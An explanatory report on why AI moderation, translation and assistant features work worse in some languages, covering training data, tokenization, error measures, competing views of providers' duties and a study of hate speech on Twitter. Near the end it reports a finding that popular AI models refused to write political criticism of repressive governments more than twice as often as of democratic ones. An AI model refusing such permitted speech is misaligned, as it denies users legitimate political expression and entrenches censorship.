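# Unequal Reliability of AI Features Across Languages: Evidence, Law and Accountability

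## How AI features come to work worse in some languages

Technology companies offer artificial intelligence (AI) features that remove abusive posts, translate messages and answer questions in a hundred languages or more. The same feature makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. The language gap is the difference between languages in a stated measure of a feature's errors, so its size depends on which errors are counted. It tends to be widest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled examples for training and testing AI, however many people speak them.

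Content moderation is the work of finding and acting on posts that break the law or a platform's rules, by software, people or both. The software is usually a classifier, a model that gives each item a score or a label such as "hate speech". Google researchers behind one such tool, Perspective, found that it flagged Italian tweets containing *sfiga*, which means roughly "bad luck", as hate speech. *Lost in Translation*, a report by Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, explains that only three of the tool's training examples had contained that string of letters, and two of them had the label "hate speech". *Sfigati*, an insult meaning "losers", begins with the same letters.

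In 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The platform's machine translation turned this into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had checked the original. Leung's study *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* describes this case and another in which Facebook's system made a violent post look harmless. The post, in Burmese, used a local slur to call for killing every Muslim in Myanmar, and the system translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

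AI assistants, such as chatbots, answer questions in ordinary language, and a common failure is a wrong answer to a simple question. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, gave several openly available models the same primary-school maths problems in eleven languages. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 95.6% of them in English and 74.4% in Swahili. Google's Gemma-3-27B, however, did better in Swahili (84.4%) than in Japanese (75.6%), although Japanese has far more text online.

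### One model for many languages

Around 2018, social media companies generally built a separate classifier for each language and each type of harm. By 2023, many had moved to a single general model, trained on text in many languages and then adapted to the task, as Nicholas and Bhatia describe in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*. One model costs less to maintain than many separate ones, and it gives some coverage in languages that have too little text for a model of their own.

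Developers build such a model in stages. They gather a very large body of text, cut it into short pieces, and train the model to predict a missing piece from the pieces around it. The model learns statistical patterns in which words occur together. Developers then adjust it on a smaller set of examples for a specific task (fine-tuning) and test it. Each stage can put some languages at a disadvantage.

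Most of the training text comes from the web. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of 53 models in 30 languages, counted the pages in each language in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often train on. English has about 41% of the pages, German 6%, Tamil 0.049% and Fijian 0.0001%, though the count probably understates languages in non-Latin scripts. English makes up an even larger share of training sets than of the web. Few developers publish the language mix of their training data, so Takase and Honda estimated it by having each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages used. English had a much larger share of these passages than of Common Crawl. The estimate is indirect, but it put the languages in roughly the right order for Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model with a published mix of about 90% English.

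*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that increasing the English share of the training data did not necessarily make fairly small models worse in other languages, provided the mix still held enough text in those languages. The experiments covered 30 languages and varied the English share from 0% to 100%. Many languages lack enough text, and the text they do have is often poor. Nicholas and Bhatia describe web text in low-resource languages as disproportionately machine-translated, mislabelled or drawn from a few sources such as Wikipedia and the Bible. For a time, entering the word "dog" two dozen times into Google Translate and translating from Maori produced a passage about the return of Jesus.

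### Cutting words into pieces

Before a model processes a sentence, a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. Developers usually choose these pieces by frequency, so strings that are common in the training text get their own entries in the vocabulary. Common English words therefore tend to stay whole, while words in other languages tend to be split into fragments. A vocabulary built this way can include the English word "riposte" but lack *escritorio*, the ordinary Spanish word for "desk".

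Tokenization causes more problems for some grammars than for others. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", joins a root for speaking to one ending for the future and another for emphasis. A frequency-based tokenizer can split the word in the middle of these parts. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in harmful-content detection and language tools for Tamil, Swahili, Quechua and North African Arabic. One of them, a Quechua linguist, reported much better results from a tokenizer designed around Quechua grammar.

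Splitting text into more tokens also raises the price, because companies charge by the token, and leaves less room for other text, because a model can handle only so many tokens at once. The usual measure is the tokenization premium, the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English equivalent. In *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), the premium is 4.46 for Hindi, 6.80 for Gujarati and 9.02 for Burmese, but 2.41 for Scottish Gaelic. Hindi has far more speakers and text than Gaelic, but Gaelic uses the Latin alphabet. In *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025), sentences average about 357 tokens in Burmese script and 50 in Latin script. According to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), small languages split about as well as large ones if they use Latin letters, but have much higher premiums if they do not. The premium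 for Tamasheq, a Berber language, fell sharply when researchers respelled it from its own Tifinagh letters into Latin ones.

The higher cost of some scripts depends on the tokenizer and is not inherent to the scripts. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) compared several tokenizers and found that the choice of tokenizer was the only factor with a statistically significant effect on these ratios. Two of the designs came close to treating all scripts alike. Commercial products differ just as widely. Burkert and colleagues found that Khmer text costs 2.2 times as much per character as English with Google's tokenizer and about six times more than that with the most expensive ones. They also caution that token counts don't directly measure whether a model understands a language. The premium is best understood as a higher price for using the feature, which may or may not come with worse answers.

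### Learning that carries over

Models work at all in low-resource languages because what they learn in one language carries over to another. For example, the Turkish words for rain (*yağmur*) and umbrella (*şemsiye*) might never appear together in the training text. The model can still connect them through English if it has linked each word to its English counterpart and "rain" often appears near "umbrella".

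*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used 774 training experiments to measure how much training on one language helps a model in another. It compared models trained half on a target language and half on a partner language with models trained on the target language alone. A score of zero means that the partner language contributed nothing, and a negative score means that it interfered. The study measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Pairs that share a script scored −0.23 on average, compared with −0.39 for pairs that do not, and a shared language family also helped. Urdu and Pashto showed marked interference with every other language in the set. Languages therefore benefit mainly when they resemble one with plenty of training data.

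Each language added to a model also tends to make it slightly worse at the others, because its capacity is limited. This effect is known as the curse of multilinguality. Nicholas and Bhatia argued in 2023 that multilingual models cannot work equally well in all languages, partly because of this effect. Longpre and colleagues confirmed the effect but found that it shrinks as models grow, which weakens that part of the argument when applied to the far larger models of 2026.

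Their other objection, which does not depend on size, is that associations carry over along with grammar. English speakers associate doves with peace, but the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an insult to a man's masculinity. A model that has learned *uso* mainly through "dove" may classify the insult as harmless.

### Few examples to tune and test on

Developers turn a general model into a hate-speech classifier by showing it posts that people have already labelled. The *sfiga* error shows how much can depend on two or three of these posts. Where labelled posts are scarce, developers often translate English ones, and this practice has continued since 2023. Newer moderation models said to cover 17 or even 119 languages still rely substantially on machine-translated English safety data, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026).

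Examples translated from English miss whatever has no English original. In Assam, in north-east India, "Bangladeshi Muslim" can be a coded slur because it casts Assamese Muslims as foreigners, while in most other places the phrase is neutral. Translated training and test sets are both unlikely to contain that use, so a classifier can pass its test and still miss the slur. The tests of GPT-4 in 26 languages that OpenAI published in 2023 all used questions translated from English.

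The alternative is to pay native speakers to write and label examples, but companies do not always find the right ones. One industry practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that the company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand.

### Dialects, mixed languages and borrowed alphabets

A menu option such as "Arabic" covers varieties that can be mutually incomprehensible in speech. Software built for one of them will make mistakes with the others. Palestinian activists have said that platforms removed their posts about human rights abuses because the posts contained a word that another Arabic-speaking community associates with a terrorist group.

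AI features can also work worse for some dialects of English. Sabadin and colleagues review studies in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. Because English has more data than any other language, they infer that a shortage of data cannot fully explain the problem and that the training labels are partly at fault.

Many people also mix two languages in one sentence, or write their own language in Latin letters because the keyboard makes that easier. Specialists in Tamil described both habits to Shahid and colleagues. Tools for collecting posts often mistook romanised or mixed text for English, and language detectors confused Tamil-English text with Kannada-English or Telugu-English text. Platforms use the detected language to decide which moderator receives a post, so a detection error can send it to the wrong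 one. Better models do not reliably fix the problem. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a vendor of safety software, tested five open systems in eleven languages. The stronger systems did markedly better in nine of them but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

A language's share of web text predicts how well AI handles it much better than its number of speakers would. Tamil has about 85 million speakers and Basque 750,000, yet Burkert and colleagues found that each makes up 0.049% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Tagalog, with some 80 million speakers, makes up 0.010%, less than Icelandic with 370,000, because the Philippine web is largely in English. Burkert and colleagues also had models translate English sentences into each language and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. Across 29 languages, the scores rose closely with the logarithm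 of web share (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

Maltese is an exception to this pattern. It has half a million speakers and 0.003% of the pages, but it scored about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because Maltese is an official EU language, which brings professionally translated documents and sustained public investment. If they are right, funding from a small language's speakers or from others can close much of the gap.

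### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how a moderation classifier performs. Prevalence is the share of all items that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule. In an invented example, two languages each have a million posts, of which 3,000 are hateful, a prevalence of 0.3%. In language A, the classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In language B, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 2%.

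| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Hateful posts flagged (recall) | 2,400 (80%) | 1,500 (50%) |
| Hateful posts missed | 600 | 1,500 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 9,970 (1% of 997,000) | 19,940 (2% of 997,000) |
| All flagged posts | 12,370 | 21,440 |
| Precision | about 19% | about 7% |

Precision is low even in language A, because hateful posts are so rare that the 1% of harmless posts wrongly flagged outnumber the hateful posts caught. Speakers of B see two and a half times as many hateful posts that the classifier missed, and twice as many of their harmless posts are flagged. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, it wrongly removes twice as many posts in B. If it sends them to human reviewers, the reviewers for B must read about fourteen flagged posts to find one hateful one, compared with about five for A.

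The platform cannot fix this by changing the score at which the classifier flags a post. Lowering that score for language B would catch more hateful posts but wrongly flag more than 19,940 harmless ones, while raising it would wrongly flag fewer harmless posts but miss more than 1,500 hateful ones. Only a classifier that better distinguishes hateful posts from harmless ones in language B would reduce both kinds of error.

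The example also shows that a single figure can easily mislead. Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier judges correctly, is 98.9% in A and 97.9% in B, which looks like a trivial difference. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 99.7%. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on prevalence. If hate were ten times as common in B, with 30,000 hateful posts in the million, the same classifier would reach a precision of about 44%, with recall still at 50% and 2% of harmless posts still wrongly flagged. That is far higher than the precision in A, but the classifier would still miss half of all hateful posts.

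### Who can see the errors

A platform can fill in such a table for each language because it has the posts and the classifier's decisions, and it can pay native speakers to label a random sample, including posts that the classifier let through. This takes effort for a language with few qualified reviewers, but the cost is modest compared with building the model.

Users have almost none of this information. Someone whose harmless post disappears cannot tell whether the removal was an isolated mistake or one of 19,940. Someone who meets abuse cannot see from the interface how much of it the software catches in other languages. Leung points out that platforms present their translation languages as equivalent options and attach no warning to machine-translated text, even in low-resource languages. Assistants' errors are also hard to spot, because a model can write fluently in a language while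 getting the meaning wrong.

Leung reports that platforms do not publish how accurate their moderation is in each language, though the EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest of them to publish some figures of this kind. In 2021 the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears final appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that Meta report its error rates by country and language. In February 2026 Meta still listed the recommendation as "in progress".

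Companies often fix faulty products without outside pressure because customers leave. This incentive is weak here, partly because users cannot compare and partly because many of these markets bring in little money. Nicholas and Bhatia argue that improving a language spoken mainly in poorer countries may not repay the cost, even if it has hundreds of millions of speakers. They also see a free-rider problem. Better public text in Amharic, for example, would help every company that trains a model on the web, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. A former Meta employee told Shahid and colleagues that the trust and safety team put the United States first because most of the revenue came from Western markets. Where neither informed users nor lost revenue pushes a provider to act, pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator, an outside auditor or a public funder.

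## Four views of what providers owe speakers of each language

Pressing a provider to do better requires some idea of what it should have done, and people who work on the problem give four main answers. Advocates of equal protection hold that whoever offers a service in a language owes its speakers about the same safety and freedom of speech as everyone else. Platforms mostly defend effort by risk, which means sending reviewers and software where the danger is greatest, whatever the language. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now adds that better AI models will close most of the gap between languages sooner than hiring could. Supporters of community control trace the gap to who owns the data, the tools and the money, and want speakers to build and govern the systems.

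These views overlap. A person can consistently believe that speakers of every language deserve equal protection and hope for better models, since that hope is mostly a prediction about technology. Meta defends both matching effort to risk and the hope for better models. Leung argues for minimum standards in every language and for handing some decisions to local bodies.

### Equal protection

The argument starts from platforms' control over their users. A platform decides which posts stay up and how widely they spread, and users cannot bargain over either. Some can hardly leave, because one platform is their main way onto the internet, as Facebook was for many people in Myanmar. Moderation errors endanger these users when the platform misses threats, and silence them when it removes legitimate posts. Leung describes a conflict in which both kinds of error occurred. An assessment of Meta's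 conduct in Israel and Palestine in May 2021 found that the company had wrongly removed more content in Arabic and missed more rule-breaking content in Hebrew.

People do not choose their first language, and human rights treaties prohibit discrimination based on language. Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) grants the covenant's rights to everyone without distinction on grounds that include race, colour, sex, language and religion. Article 26 adds a general right to equality and non-discrimination, according to the Equal Rights Trust's page *Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR)*. The UN General Assembly resolution that adopted this covenant and the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* cites the UN Charter's earlier call for respect for rights "without distinction as to race, sex, language or religion".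 Article 4 of the civil and political covenant lets states suspend some rights in a public emergency, but not in a way that discriminates solely on the ground of language (United Nations website). Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also name language as a prohibited ground of discrimination.

Since these treaties bind states, advocates who extend the argument to companies rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply the rights in the two covenants to corporate conduct. Meta (2026) commits itself to these principles in its human rights report for 2025. Under equality and non-discrimination, it lists the risk that some languages and dialects "may be more challenging to moderate than others". Meta therefore accepts that the language gap raises a question of equality, though its wording attributes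 the difficulty to the languages rather than to its own choices.

Others go further. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, Fernand de Varennes, then the Special Rapporteur on minority issues, described hate speech as mainly a minority issue and concluded that platforms and states share an urgent duty to act on it. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics first published in 2018, say that users should not be at a disadvantage because of their language, country or region. Apple, Meta, Google, Reddit and Twitter have endorsed them.

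Few advocates ask for identical service in every language, and Leung calls that demand unreasonable. Leung instead proposes minimum standards. Platforms would have to recognise every language their users write in and employ a minimum number of reviewers for each language, in proportion to its users. They would also publish error rates by language, tell users in their own language where moderation falls short, and translate their rules. As of 2025, Facebook published its rules in 97 languages, about 85% of those it officially supports. These did not include Pashto or Dari, the official languages of Afghanistan, so some five million Afghan users had no version of the rules in either language.

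The argument is weakest where it extends states' obligations to companies. Leung concedes that the Guiding Principles have no legal force. When Rohingya groups in the refugee camps of Bangladesh asked Meta to put $1 million towards an education project, the company declined, although it had acknowledged that people used Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar. Most language rights in existing treaties are also what Leung calls "tolerance-oriented". They stop a state from penalising people for using their language, but they do not oblige anyone to pay for services in it. On this reading, a company whose classifier works poorly in a language has not provided a service, which is different from discriminating against its speakers.

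That reply applies to abuse that a classifier misses, which does look like a missing service, but not to wrongful removals, where the platform has taken down a post that its own rules allow. Holders of this view can also say that the platform's control over speech creates a moral duty, whether or not a treaty turns it into law.

If the duty covers only the languages a provider officially offers, the cheapest way to comply is to offer fewer, and Facebook has added interface languages and dropped them a few years later. Leung would instead require platforms to support any language that passes a set level of use. This would remove the incentive to drop languages, but speakers of languages below the threshold would get nothing from it.

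### Effort by risk

Platforms argue that people, rather than languages, have an equal claim to protection, and that scarce reviewer time should go where it prevents the most harm. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes such a system, in which software ranks posts for human review by severity, virality (how fast a post is spreading) and the likelihood that the post breaks a rule. Posts about terrorism or suicide go near the front because they can lead to harm offline.

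The argument also depends on the claim that much harmful content needs no knowledge of a language. "Not all content requires language expertise," Meta writes, and gives nudity as its example. A worldwide pool of reviewers handles such reports wherever they come from. The company's figures for posts removed from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025 give some support to the claim:

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share removed by software |
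|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Spam and nudity made up 58% of the 23.8 million removals, and software handled nearly all of them. The three categories that depend most on what the words mean made up only 12%. But removals are a poor measure of harm, since one call to violence can do more harm than thousands of spam posts. The table also suggests that software handles the smallest share of removals in those three categories, so speakers depend most on human reviewers there.

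Spending the same amount on each language can leave far more violations undetected than dividing the money by volume. Suppose a platform can pay 100 reviewers, each of whom can check 200 flagged posts a day, and one flagged post in ten breaks the rules. A large language has 20,000 flagged posts a day and a small one has 200. If each language gets 50 reviewers, all the posts in the small language are checked, but 10,000 in the large language go unread, including about 1,000 violations. If the small language gets one reviewer and the large one gets 99, all the posts in the small language are still checked, and only 200 in the large language go unread, including about 20 violations. The example rules out an equal split as a way to provide equal protection, but not equal protection itself, whose advocates want comparable results rather than comparable budgets.

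Risk also changes, and a provider can reassign a central pool as it does. Meta says that it can quickly redeploy reviewers when a crisis begins. It also says that in countries in conflict it may search for hateful posts by default, as it did in Libya in 2025, instead of waiting for users to report them. It has treated Ethiopia as a country at the highest level of risk since late 2020 and built classifiers for Amharic and Oromo, two of the country's most widely used languages. The Digital Services Act similarly requires very large platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. A provider that follows this view ranks all its work by risk and promises no fixed capacity to any one language.

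The system fails when the provider misjudges which posts need language skill. Leung describes a video of violence against gay men in Nigeria. Its caption was in English, but the people in it spoke Igbo, which has 33 million speakers. Meta's software labelled the video as English and sent it to English-speaking reviewers, three of whom found no violation. On appeal, the software labelled it as Swahili. The video drew more than 3.6 million views over five months before the Oversight Board ordered its removal. By Meta's own criteria, it should have been reviewed first because the content was severe and spreading fast.

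More fundamentally, the provider estimates risk with the same tools whose reliability is in question. If the classifier catches only one violation in ten in the small language above, the 20 violations that the reviewer finds stand for 200 that users have posted, and nothing in the queue reveals the other 180. Violations in that language then appear rare because the classifier misses most of them. Measuring virality by total views has a similar flaw. A post with 50,000 views will not rank high on a worldwide list, even if it has reached half the speakers of its language.

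Since January 2025 Meta has also relied on user reports before acting on less severe violations. People who cannot read the rules find it harder to make such reports. Commercial and political priorities can also influence the ranking, even though it is supposed to be based on risk. According to a whistleblower cited by Leung, the company prioritized campaigns in the United States and Western Europe and those by adversaries such as Russia and Iran, and neglected abuses in smaller countries.

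Defenders of effort by risk can accept all this and keep the principle. A provider could have native speakers check a random sample of posts in each language, including posts that the software did not flag, and could count a post's reach as a share of the speakers of its language. Its ranking would then follow real harm more closely. But random samples require some competent readers in every language, including those that seem quiet. Providers would therefore need a minimum capacity for each language, which is a large part of what advocates of equal protection ask for. The two sides would still disagree about how high that minimum should be.

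### Better models

Hiring can cover only so many languages. Meta's review teams work in a little over 80 of the world's roughly 7,000. For a language with few speakers, a provider may not find enough qualified people to cover a day's shifts, let alone specialists in terrorism or child abuse. A large multilingual model can handle a new language at little extra cost because some of what it learns from other languages carries over, and the curse of multilinguality weakens as models grow. A provider can also switch software from one language to another within hours. Automation also spares people some distressing work, a benefit that industry practitioners stressed to Shahid and colleagues.

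In a March announcement, Meta (2026) made this case for its own platforms, saying that its more advanced AI enforcement systems work in languages that 98% of people online speak, compared with about 80 languages before. It said the systems can add capacity in any language as needed and keep up with slang, code words and the meanings of emoji. Over the next few years, the company says, it will deploy them wherever they consistently do better than its current methods, and will rely less on outside firms that supply reviewers. People will still write the rules and make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against losing an account.

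Some early results are good. In tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models with a fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of what people viewed at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Progress in speech may matter even more for small languages. In 2025 Meta released speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, 500 of them low-resource. Meta presents them as a way to widen access to knowledge, but they could also help with moderation. Platforms often moderate video by reading its transcript, so videos in languages without transcripts largely escape that check.

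Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports these results by policy area, such as scams or impersonation, rather than by language, and several of these areas depend less on language than hate speech does. The 98% figure describes coverage, not accuracy, and leaves out about 120 million of the roughly six billion people online. Under Meta's wording, an Igbo speaker who also knows English could even count as covered through English.

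The promise to deploy only what beats current methods also protects small languages less than it seems to. Suppose the old system gets 10% of decisions wrong in every language. A new one gets 5% wrong in the languages that make up 95% of posts, and 20% wrong in the rest. The overall error rate falls to 5.75%, but the rate in the smaller languages doubles. Meta says that it evaluates its models for fairness as well as accuracy, but has not said whether a model must beat current methods in each language separately. Even a model that did so could still be poor in languages where the old system barely worked.

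The Oversight Board's four co-chairs took a middle position a few days after the announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues agreed that the plan could improve moderation in low-resource languages, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its tests so that outsiders can see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. Leung is more sceptical of the whole line of argument. Platforms have long answered failures by saying their technology is improving, and Leung thinks this diverts attention from their decisions about money and staff.

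This view could be right even though it is a familiar excuse, and models have improved a great deal since 2023. It also has the advantage of being testable. If Meta published recall and precision by language before and after each change, outsiders could see within a year or two whether the gap was closing. The independent evidence so far is mixed, since the stronger systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested did better in most languages but not in all.

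### Community control

Shahid and colleagues explain the shortage of text and labelled examples that the arguments so far take as given. Colonial governments and churches suppressed many local languages, so speakers wrote and published less in them, and institutions were later slower to digitise the texts that existed. The training text for Quechua still includes old Bible translations and other colonial-era writing. The researchers call this pattern coloniality, the persistence of unequal relations after colonial rule has ended, and see it at every stage of building a moderation system.

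The first issue is who controls the data. Users produce posts without pay, and companies decide who may study them. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts, and TikTok has limited research access to the United States and Europe. A Swahili specialist in Tanzania described how this limits research. During the violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people spread hatred with the word *madoadoa*, or "spots". By the 2022 election they had switched to phrases from a popular song. Without access to the posts from either period, the researcher cannot study how the code changed, and so cannot help build a classifier to detect the next code.

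Whoever labels the data decides what counts as abuse. A team working on Tamil found that people used "shuttlecock" as a slur for Muslim women who wear the burka. It also found that comments such as "you are my sweetheart", which gig workers (usually men) would mark as harmless, were often part of a wider harassment campaign. The team caught these cases because feminist activists and survivors of harassment did the labelling.

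Inadequate tools and a lack of money are also obstacles. Software that trims words to their root turned a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", and the classifier did not flag it. Engineers in Kenya and Tanzania had no local source for the specialised chips they needed and relied on contacts in the United States. When a group of Quechua linguists approached Google, the company proposed that they work as volunteers.

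If this account is right, a larger model from the same company would not remove the main causes. Shahid and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to fund local research groups such as Masakhane, a network for African languages, and to open platform data to vetted researchers everywhere. They also want companies to test their systems against benchmarks that speakers design, and to pay for the work. Karya, a non-profit data company in India, pays its workers nearly 20 times the local minimum wage.

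Control also includes the right to refuse. Leung reports that the Mapuche nation in Chile threatened to sue Microsoft for releasing a version of Windows in their language, Mapudungun, without permission. Some Māori have declined to take part in digital libraries because their traditions do not support the free circulation of knowledge. A provider that follows only the equal protection view might proceed in both cases, believing it was doing its duty.

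The interviews with specialists are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but they do not show how much of the error rate each one causes. Several of the specialists run or work for local start-ups and research groups that would gain from the funding, though they may still be right.

A harder problem for this view is its idea of a community, because native speakers are not neutral. In 2015, when Facebook had only two reviewers for Burmese, one appeared to be leaving anti-Muslim posts up and removing posts by peace activists. During the war in Tigray, moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced what counted as ethnic hate speech, and minority colleagues had little say. Communities can also disagree about who speaks for them. Facebook and Microsoft recruited young speakers of K'ichee', a Mayan language, to translate their products without consulting the elders who traditionally have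 authority over the language.

Moderating one's own community can be dangerous too. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that community notes are no match* reports on the Oversight Board's review of Meta's plan to extend community notes, which users write to add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. The Board saw risks to the security and even the lives of contributors in repressive countries if their anonymity failed. It advised Meta to leave such countries out until the company could show that it protects contributors.

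To address bias, Leung would have regional units with local knowledge apply a platform's rules and let an international body review their decisions. Shahid and colleagues could add that central moderators aren't neutral either and know less about the place. Both replies have some force, but they move the view from full community control towards shared control, with companies still paying most of the cost. The view also doesn't require volunteers to run moderation for a whole platform. The AI company Cohere, for instance, added African-language datasets from HausaNLP, a research group, to its multilingual model.

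### Better moderation can also help censors

A system that can detect hate speech in a minority's language can also be used to detect dissent in it. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, people who livestreamed in minority languages received warnings to switch to Mandarin or lose their stream. According to Leung, the company was also under pressure to build software to detect Uyghur automatically and cut off its speakers. Language detection failed in the Nigerian case, and every platform would need it to meet Leung's own minimum standards.

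The danger does not depend on the provider's intentions. Platforms generally comply with local law, and Meta's users cannot appeal to the company when a government has ordered a removal. Meta reports that government requests to restrict content have been increasing, and for 2025 it published case studies of requests to restrict political speech in 17 countries, from Austria and Germany to Tanzania and Vietnam. AI models may add restrictions of their own. In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board reported that popular models refused to produce political criticism more than twice as often when the target was a repressive government rather than a more democratic one, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board called this "censorship by proxy". It compared governments, not languages, but a minority under a repressive government would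 face both kinds of problem.

The worry applies more to some improvements than to others. Higher precision means fewer wrongful removals, which doesn't help censors. Higher recall is riskier, because a classifier that finds 90% of the posts in a category helps whoever defines the category. However, Shahid and colleagues note that many governments have responded to platforms' moderation failures with censorship or with laws that force companies to keep data inside the country. Leaving a language unmoderated therefore doesn't reliably protect its speakers from the state.

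Community control offers the best protection in principle, since speakers could decline a tool they judge too dangerous. But a government that can coerce a platform can usually coerce a community group too, so this protection is weakest where speakers need it most. The remaining safeguards are rules about who may order a removal and whether the public learns of it, and improving the model's accuracy cannot replace them.

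### Where the views part

Several of the disagreements are about facts:

- How large is the gap in moderation, in AI assistants and in translation, and who bears the errors?
- Do the figures that platforms publish for each language measure reliability?
- Does the gap come mainly from technical limits, which better models might remove, or from decisions about staff, testing and money?
- What does the law already require for each language?
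- Which forms of accountability change what providers do?

Others are moral, and better data would not settle them:

- Do providers owe speakers equal results, a guaranteed minimum, or only a fair place in the queue?
- Does the duty come from offering a service in a language, or from the fact that people use it there?
- Who may accept or refuse a system on behalf of a language's speakers?

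## How large the gap is in content moderation

The best evidence on live posts comes from a single day of Twitter in 2022. Publicly available hate-speech detectors did worst in Turkish, Arabic and Indonesian, but they did worse in English than in French, Spanish or Portuguese. Hateful tweets disappeared at roughly similar rates in all eight languages checked. Test sets, which are collections of posts or invented sentences with known answers, cover more languages and newer software. They show serious failures in a few languages, and in one comparison the gap between languages was wider for the stronger systems. However, high scores on test sets have been a poor predictor of how well detectors work on real posts.

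### Finding hate in a day of tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, began with all 375 million tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X. They drew 45,000 original tweets in each of eight languages. Two thirds of these were a random sample, and the rest favoured tweets with the most early likes, replies and shares. They also drew 45,000 tweets from users in each of four countries where English was the main language on Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 540,000.

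Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. They followed Twitter's policy, under which a tweet was hateful if it attacked people over a protected characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Ordinary insults counted as offensive. By this standard, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the languages.

The researchers then tested Perspective, the Google tool that misread *sfiga*, and up to five popular open classifiers in each language. They kept the best detector for each language, which was Perspective in all eight. They scored the detectors by average precision, which summarizes what share of a detector's flags are correct as its operator lowers the threshold to catch more hate. A detector that ranked every hateful tweet above every other tweet would score 1, while one that ranked tweets at random would score about the prevalence of hateful tweets,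 or 0.003 on average.

| Language | Hateful tweets in a random 30,000 | Best detector's average precision | Hateful tweets gone after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 | 20% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 | 18% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 | 9% |
| German | 74 | 0.12 | 16% |
| English | 58 | 0.11 | 26% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 | 22% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 | 24% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 | 23% |

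The three non-European languages score lowest, but English scores only slightly higher, at about a third of the French score. Scores can vary as much within one language as between languages. In the country samples, the best detector scored 0.28 on tweets from India, 0.10 on tweets from Kenya, 0.07 on tweets from the United States and 0.05 on tweets from Nigeria.

Some of the spread reflects how common hate was in each language, because average precision tends to rise with prevalence. Dividing each score by the score that random ranking would get roughly corrects for this. French then scores about 50 times random, English nearly 60, Indonesian nearly 70 and Portuguese about 190, while Arabic scores about 30 and Turkish 4. The Portuguese figure rests on only 32 hateful tweets, so it deserves little weight. The corrected scores suggest that detection was not much worse in Indonesian than in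 English, but was much worse in Arabic and especially Turkish.

The Turkish result is probably due to Perspective not supporting Turkish, as *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day, points out. The researchers found only one open classifier for Turkish, and it did even worse than Perspective. Rare hate and careless labelling do not explain the result, since hate was more common in Turkish than in any other language except French, and the Turkish labellers agreed with each other more than those of any other language.

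The researchers also gave the tweets to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a definition of hate speech but no sample posts to learn from. It caught much of the hate speech, but only by flagging so many harmless tweets that its precision was very low. Newer models may do better. The older detectors' mistakes were largely tweets that were rude but not hateful, which made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets they scored highest. Other mistakes were tweets that quoted hate speech to report or condemn it.

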